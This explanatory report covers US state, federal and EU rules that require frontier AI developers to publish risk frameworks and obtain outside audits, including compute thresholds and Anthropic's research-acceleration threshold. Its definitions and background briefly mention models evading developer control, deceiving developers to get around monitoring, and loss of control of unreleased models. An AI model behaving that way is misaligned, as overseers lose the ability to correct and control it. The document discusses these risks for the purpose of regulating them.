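# Mandatory risk frameworks and third-party verification for frontier AI developers

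## What the rules respond to and which laws and bills exist

Frontier AI laws apply to the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They all require these companies to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and Illinois also requires the companies to hire outsiders to check that they follow their plans. The United States has no federal law of this kind, though members of both houses of Congress spent much of 2026 drafting one. Proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois by having licensed private bodies judge whether the plans are good enough.

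### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, which US laws usually put at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most developed federal proposal, counts computation from the original training run and any later training that substantially changes the model. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, but it is useful because a company can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

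A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also meets a revenue or spending test and has the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act adds a higher tier, the very large frontier developer.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. In the U.S. House of Representatives bill it means a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

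- provides help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The bill excludes risks from information a model provides if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The bill's definition of property leaves out the lost value of shares, so losses from a stock market crash would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

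The definition requires a "single incident", so a model that helped ten thousand separate swindlers steal $200,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses and still fall outside it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal and state texts, found this condition in the state laws but not in the discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act; the sponsors later added it to the Act itself. These laws also exclude biased hiring tools, job losses and most everyday misuse of chatbots. The definition concerns risk rather than harm, so a developer's duties apply even if no one has been hurt.

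A risk framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written protocols for assessing, limiting and managing catastrophic risk. A transparency report is what a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. A critical safety incident is an event that the developer must report to government. The FRONTIER Act's list of these incidents covers theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it releases the model.

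### Why a developer's own account was not enough

Until these laws, outsiders learned about the dangers of a new model mainly from the company that built it, or from testers the company had chosen to let in. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a writer from the organisation Fathom, complained that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose while racing to justify billions in investment. Fathom has a stake in this, since it devised the system of licensed outside verifiers that Congress is now considering. But a company that has spent heavily on a model and wants to release it before a rival does is still poorly placed to be the only judge of whether release is safe.

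Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, made a sharper accusation in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure reveals only what the companies choose to share. The letter is advocacy and provides no documentation for its charges. Its strongest point concerns models used only inside a company, because nobody outside can test them, whereas customers, journalists and independent researchers can at least test a released model.

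Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that an attack by OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, made the need for safeguards widely known, although state legislators had already been working on outside audits. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the attack by seeking to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act.

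Outside assessors have less reason than developers to shade the results, but they would not necessarily do better, because they may well be using the same imperfect tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than an internal review. It also concedes that evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure remain very hard to build, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

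### Disclosure, compliance and adequacy

Outside checking can mean different things, and much of the argument over these laws comes from confusing them. For example, a developer's framework might promise to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus, and to withhold any model that scores above 80 percent. Publishing that promise is disclosure. Compliance is whether the company tested every model and withheld those that scored above the threshold. Adequacy is whether 80 percent is a sensible threshold and whether the test measures the danger at all.

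A compliance audit is an outside check of whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires. An adequacy assessment is an outside judgment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to publish a framework and, each year, to hire a third party in which it has no financial interest to report whether it has substantially complied. A very large frontier developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess adequacy on a continuing basis. An IVO is a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or models. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, says the auditor certifies that a company keeps to its own framework, while the IVO assesses whether that framework, properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic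 risk.

The difference between checking compliance and assessing adequacy matters because the developer writes the framework. An auditor can accurately certify full compliance with a weak plan. A law that checks only compliance also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague or modest commitments are the easiest to keep. In principle, an adequacy assessment addresses this by judging the plan itself.

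An adequacy assessment is also much harder to carry out than a compliance audit. The Transparency Coalition likens AI auditors to the accounting firms that check the books of large companies. The comparison suits a compliance audit reasonably well, because the auditor can check records against a written commitment. It suits an adequacy assessment poorly, because accountants work from accepted standards and AI assessors mostly have none. The Coalition says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one, released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The FRONTIER Act's own standard is broad. It accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, so an IVO would have to assess the benefits as well as the dangers.

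### From company policy to statute

Companies wrote the first risk frameworks themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. There was no legal penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, and companies could still rewrite their own policies.

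Legislators then made this practice mandatory. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which is broader than catastrophic risk. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice sets out a framework for doing this, which providers can follow to show compliance. California followed with SB 53 in September 2025 and New York with the RAISE Act in December.

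CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The best-known failure is California's SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53. Laws modelled on existing practice make that practice binding and violations punishable, which is a real gain, but they do not raise the standard very far.

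In 2026 the states moved on to outside checking. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits and sets rules on what auditors can see and what the developer must publish. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it sets up no licensing system for the auditors. In California, as the Transparency Coalition describes the measures, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California has no general duty on frontier developers to hire a registered auditor. Virginia does not yet have an audit requirement or a register. Its legislators ordered a study of IVO licensing after dropping an earlier version of SB 384 that would have set up a licensing system immediately.

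The table gives each instrument in order of date. "Yes" means that the text requires the item of at least some frontier developers.

| Instrument | Date and status | Risk framework | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force since August 2024; Code published July 2025 | Yes, through the Code or equivalent measures | No | No private assessor; the EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself |
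| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Enacted 2026 | No | No | No; study of IVO licensing |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by a licensed IVO | Yes, by a licensed IVO |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Yes | Yes, annual | No |
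| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 23, 2026; no committee vote recorded by September 9 | Yes | Yes, annual | Yes, for very large developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026 | No | No; register of auditors | No; standards for IVOs |

### Where Congress stands

The Great American AI Act was a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covered layoffs and AI literacy as well as frontier models, and proposed three years of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported an early complaint from a safety group that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to a summary from Trahan's office, licensed IVOs would check both compliance and adequacy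 for every large frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office describes as part of the same framework, assigns compliance checks to ordinary third-party auditors and reserves IVOs for the biggest companies.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In late August Subramanyam, a sponsor, was still pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action beyond introduction and referral as of September 9. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act could be among them only if a committee approved it between those two dates.

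The House Science Committee voted in June on a different Obernolte bill. That bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and standards, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Senators have been working on their own bills, and none reported by early October was a companion to the FRONTIER Act. Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the most prominent one. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bipartisan bill as early as mid-September. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote on September 14 that the three negotiators had published no text. The reported terms are stronger than anything in the table. Developers would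 owe a duty of care that requires them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The state would therefore take over much of the judgment about adequacy from a private verifier. The negotiators were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 15 that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a set of principles that call for a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

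## Which developers and models are covered

Most duties in the American laws depend on a compute test for frontier models and a revenue or spending test for large developers. A developer that meets only the compute test has light duties, mainly publishing transparency reports and reporting critical safety incidents. A developer that meets both must also write and follow a risk framework. The EU uses only a compute test, and its threshold is one-tenth as high.

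| Instrument | Training compute | Size test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10^26, plus over $50 million revenue | Close to the state test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending, both over 36 months |
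| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending, both over 36 months |

The FRONTIER Act figures come from the bill as introduced in July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19.

### Counting the operations

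The three state laws define their thresholds in essentially the same terms, according to a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, they count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) as well as the original training run. The U.S. House text of that Act gives the threshold as ten times 26, plainly a misprint, since 260 operations is far too few to train a frontier model.

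A company can come under these laws before it finishes a model. According to the National Law Review, California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same words. The Illinois law covers any company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state.

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so their estimates include only those parameters.

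Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, operations, which is below the US threshold. Doubling the parameters to 1 trillion raises the total to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. Both totals are well over the EU threshold. The smaller model could still become a frontier model in the US if its developer used more than another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning.

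The result also depends on what counts as one operation. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, follows the usual convention of counting that step as two operations, but notes that some sources count it as one. A developer that counted it as one would report 6 × 10^25 operations for the trillion-parameter model, which would put it below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not specify which count to use, though a regulator could easily do so in guidance.

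EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or reach warrant it. Neither the state laws nor the July bill gives an American regulator a comparable power.

### Revenue and spending

The state test is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. California's legislators first set the threshold at $100 million and then raised it to $500 million, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

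The FRONTIER Act would recalculate a developer's size every month, based on the previous 36 months. It would also combine affiliates' figures, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition omits a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is very unlikely to be what the sponsors meant.

A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter either of the bill's upper tiers. Spending counts if it goes to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The list does not mention running finished models for customers, which is a large part of an AI company's computing costs.

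The biggest companies would probably pass the spending test anyway. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If only a third of that was for development, three such quarters would add up to about $10 billion in development spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on the same items in all of 2023, so a developer can move through these tiers quickly.

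The sponsors support tiers because they think oversight should fall on the companies most able to cause a catastrophe and to bear the cost of compliance. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, as saying "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". That is reasonable, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Two hypothetical firms illustrate this. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has no affiliates.

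The first firm has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. All three states would treat it as a large frontier developer, so it would need a risk framework in each and, from 2028, an annual compliance audit in Illinois. It falls $200 million short of the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, so it would not have to meet the federal framework, audit and registration requirements or submit regular summaries of risk from internal use. If the federal law also displaced the state ones, no American law would require the firm to have a framework.

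The second firm has earned $40 million in revenue over three years and spent $3 billion, most of it investors' money. It avoids the heavier duties under all of these laws because its revenue is below the states' thresholds and $10 million below the FRONTIER Act's. It might not count as a frontier developer at all under the Great American AI Act draft. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft applies a $50 million revenue floor even to the lowest tier. If the firm used its model only internally, it would not have to produce a transparency report either, because that duty applies only when a developer deploys a model to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

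The second case is more worrying. A laboratory with no product and billions to spend on research could train a very dangerous model that nobody outside had used. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is evidently aimed at such companies, but the bill can miss them because it requires developers to pass both tests. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover the first firm as well as the second. The second firm might also be covered by an accident of drafting, because the bill does not define gross revenue and interest might count. A firm with $1 billion in the bank at 4 percent would earn $120 million in interest over three years.

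### Claude models below the line

The strongest challenge to the compute threshold came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The total appears to include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

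Anthropic may still be covered by the American laws. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold, and "most" allows for several. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. This is an outsider's guess, but plausible. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so one such model is enough to make it a large frontier developer.

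The FRONTIER Act requires a framework that applies to "each frontier model" of the developer, and a transparency report when the developer deploys a new frontier model. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also refer to frontier models. Models below the compute threshold don't count as frontier models, so a large developer could release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that outperformed everything on the market, and the bill would not require it to assess that model, report on it, or tell the government if someone stole its weights. The state laws use the same definition and have the same gap. A developer may choose to apply its framework to such models, but these laws don't require it to.

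The EU's lower threshold does better here. It would cover a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is five times the EU threshold but half the American one.

The 10^26 threshold still covers at least one model. Our World in Data reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. Kaplan's remark is a reason to distrust outside estimates, but the model would exceed the threshold even if this one were nine times too high. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models.

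### Who can move the thresholds

Before Kaplan's disclosure, lawyers worried more that a fixed threshold would cover too many companies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and widen the law's scope. Our World in Data estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, which supports this warning. At that rate, a developer that used 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train its latest model would exceed the American threshold with next year's.

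Better training methods, by contrast, let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Nesov guessed that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the computation needed to about a third. If so, a developer could now match a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations with about 10^26, which is the legal threshold. The same threshold can therefore come to cover more companies with ordinary models while missing efficient models that are dangerous.

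The FRONTIER Act deals only with the first problem. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them, and requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. An official who concluded that the 10^26 compute threshold was too high would have to ask Congress for a new law. Yet the same provision directs the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

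California's process is slower but can either broaden or narrow coverage. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass any change. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, though Parliament can object.

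### Compute, capability or company size

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. For that choice, the statute requires the Department of Technology to consider how well developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, Public.Law).

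A company can calculate a model's training compute when it budgets for chips, so under a compute threshold it can know early whether the model will be covered and put security and testing in place before the model exists. The cost of that much compute also keeps universities and most startups out of scope, so the rules need no list of exemptions. However, compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Independent researchers had been trying to estimate the compute behind Claude models and, according to Kaplan, were usually wrong.

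Critics of compute thresholds would rather regulate models by capability. A capability test would cover a dangerous model trained with too little compute to meet the threshold, and exempt a harmless one that exceeds it. But nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then thieves could have stolen the weights or the developer could have started using the model internally. Finding dangerous capabilities is also one of the main purposes of a risk framework, so a developer would have to do much of what the law requires to learn whether the law applied.

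Pretraining loss might be a compromise. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a more efficient method produces a lower loss for the same compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to set voluntary limits on their own progress, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A legal threshold based on it would miss much of what makes a model dangerous, and regulators would still depend on the developer for the number.

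Other proposals base coverage mainly on the company. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on one model. Spending is easier to verify than computing operations, and research spending includes the experiments that lead to better methods. But these thresholds are low and could cover companies whose models pose little danger. The Reason Foundation objects instead that if five or ten more states write their own definitions, developers will have to deal with many different ones. It would prefer states to align with common national and international standards.

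A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combined the two approaches. According to a January 2026 analysis by the Legislative Analyst's Office, a state commission would regulate companies of a certain scale if they also had systems above a capability threshold that it would set. The scale thresholds include $1 billion in capital raised for AI and $500 million in annual AI research spending. The second invented firm, which spends $3 billion over three years, would easily exceed the research threshold. It could still escape regulation if the commission set the capability threshold badly or was slow to update it.

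California's government has since suggested wider coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Hashim and colleagues reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Applying standards to all AI companies would end the argument over thresholds, but the standards would have to be modest or small companies would bear costs out of proportion to their risk.

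A narrower change would fix most of the problem Kaplan revealed. The law could still use compute to determine which developers it covers, but require a covered developer's framework to include every model about as capable as its frontier models, however little compute went into it. The extra burden would be small because the developer already tests its models against one another. To cover a company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations, legislators would also need a standalone spending test or a lower compute threshold.

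## The duty to write, publish and follow a risk framework

California requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a risk framework. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same verbs. The duty to comply matters most because it makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. However, what counts as a breach depends largely on what the company chose to promise.

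California's duty has applied since January 2026. New York's begins on January 1, 2027, under amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that its framework duty does not begin until January 1, 2028. The FRONTIER Act would give developers until one year after enactment or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, to comply.

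### From threshold to release

The three state laws list the same ten topics that a framework must cover. Three of them, in the text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), form a sequence:

1. The developer defines thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses its frontier models against them.
2. It applies mitigations based on the results.
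3. It reviews the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that can guide a biology student through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, and testers find that a new model can do so. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a second model to screen conversations, and pays specialists to try to get past both safeguards. A committee reads the results and decides whether to release the model. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches each step, but nothing in the ten topics forbids releasing the model if the specialists got past the safeguards.

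A framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework. It must explain how the developer draws on national and international standards and when the developer will revise the framework. It must also address catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

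One topic the framework must cover is the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations. California requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" this, so a developer that planned to use no third parties could presumably say so and comply with the statute.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter, requiring a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A statement such as "We take a risk-based approach to thresholds" arguably describes an approach, but it is hard to call it detailed. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* kept California's wording in the version that went between the chambers.

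All three states require a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The FRONTIER Act's list is close to the states'. The U.S. House of Representatives text has no separate item for applying mitigations, although two other items refer to "such mitigation" as if there were one. It also omits the states' item on models that circumvent oversight. But it covers any decision to use a model internally, while the states cover only extensive internal use.

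The bill is also weaker than California's law on false statements. California bars a large developer from making materially misleading statements about whether it complies with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill's equivalent covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knew were inaccurate.

### What the EU Code adds

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) prescribes much more of the process. A provider that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The American definitions of catastrophic risk do not include harmful manipulation. The provider must also search for other systemic risks its model might pose.

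For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail.

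If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before continuing, for example by restricting the model, holding it back or withdrawing it. The framework must also estimate when the provider will have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, which gives regulators some warning.

The Code requires less public disclosure than American laws do. Developers must give the EU's AI Office the full framework, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. American laws require developers to publish the framework itself on their websites, subject to redactions.

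| | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Provider, within the Code's rules on tiers |
| If the risk is too high | The developer's own framework decides | The developer's own framework decides | Provider must reduce the risk before going ahead |
| After a material change | Publish new version and reasons within 30 days | Publish reasons within 30 days | Record the reasons and give the AI Office the new version within five business days |
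| Who can read the framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | AI Office in full; public in summary |

Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Both companies must still comply with the AI Act, which is what the Commission enforces.

The Act delayed the Commission's powers to investigate and fine these providers until August 2, 2026, a year after their duties began. Providers whose models were already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission also promised signatories that, for the first year, it would help those that fell short instead of treating them as violators. EU regulators have therefore had only four months in which they could punish a provider for a poor framework.

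### Developers choose their own thresholds

The main weakness of the American laws is that developers set their own thresholds for danger. A developer can choose a threshold that nobody can measure, and change it when a new model gets close to it.

The 30-day rule does little to prevent this, because it gives developers 30 days after a change to publish it. A California developer could raise a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2 that the old framework would not have allowed, and publish the new framework with its reasons on March 31. A prosecutor could argue that the developer must comply with its published framework, which on March 2 was still the old one. The statute does not resolve this, but a rule that changes take effect only on publication would, with almost no burden on developers.

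There is a serious case for leaving thresholds to companies. Ziosi and colleagues write in their Carnegie report that governments face a dilemma, because rules made too early can entrench policies that do not work, while rules made too late leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and publish the evidence, while government checks their claims. Lawmakers can then use the frameworks as evidence for writing better laws later, and critics can compare one version with the next. The report leaves open how detailed California should require frameworks to be.

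The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment, covering every item on the bill's list, and to review them at least once a year. The first frameworks would be due about six months after the requirements are due. Federal agencies often need more than 180 days to propose a rule, take comments and finish it. If the requirements were not ready in time, developers would still have to write their first frameworks, but without the Under Secretary's minimum requirements to follow.

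The usual objection to fixed rules is that they would become outdated, and this is a strong objection to numerical thresholds. If a regulator had chosen a test score in 2024 as the sign of a dangerous model, ordinary models might well have exceeded it by now, and companies would have learned to train their models to get around the test.

Rules about the form of a threshold would last longer because they do not depend on how capable models are next year. The Under Secretary could require developers to specify, for every threshold, the test or evidence that would show a model had crossed it and what they would then do, and to keep the threshold in force until they published a replacement. The bill allows such rules but does not require them, so a weak set of minimum requirements could mostly repeat the statute.

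### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Even a numerical threshold can leave much to judgment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set its highest threshold for research ability at a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods.

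Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It set the threshold at two years of that growth within a single year, which is 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, and rounded this to 1,000-fold. Either actual or projected growth could meet the threshold.

The policy in force two years later still counted either observed or expected acceleration. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

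Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The 2024 policy also set its line at a doubling, but METR measured a different quantity against a different period, so its estimate does not prove that Anthropic had already crossed that line. Outsiders cannot easily work out whether it had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

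Acting on expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits until it observes a dangerous acceleration may have too little time to strengthen its security. Relying on forecasts also makes the threshold harder to enforce, because an auditor can check whether a model passed a test but can hardly prove what executives expected. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its forecast. A less careful company with the same data could forecast slower progress and declare nothing, and it would be difficult to show that it had broken its framework.

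The legal status of this threshold is also uncertain. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53. California can enforce the promises in the compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically binding, although a misleading statement about it could still break the law. Other companies can also keep two documents, and their lawyers have every reason to put the ambitious promises in the voluntary one.

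### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed scoring of frameworks. It grades the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would tolerate or named a capability at which they would pause development.

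The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records to estimate the chance that a pump fails, and nobody has such records for an AI model that tries to deceive its developer. But the study also found that a company adopting the best practice already in the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 52 percent, well above any single framework.

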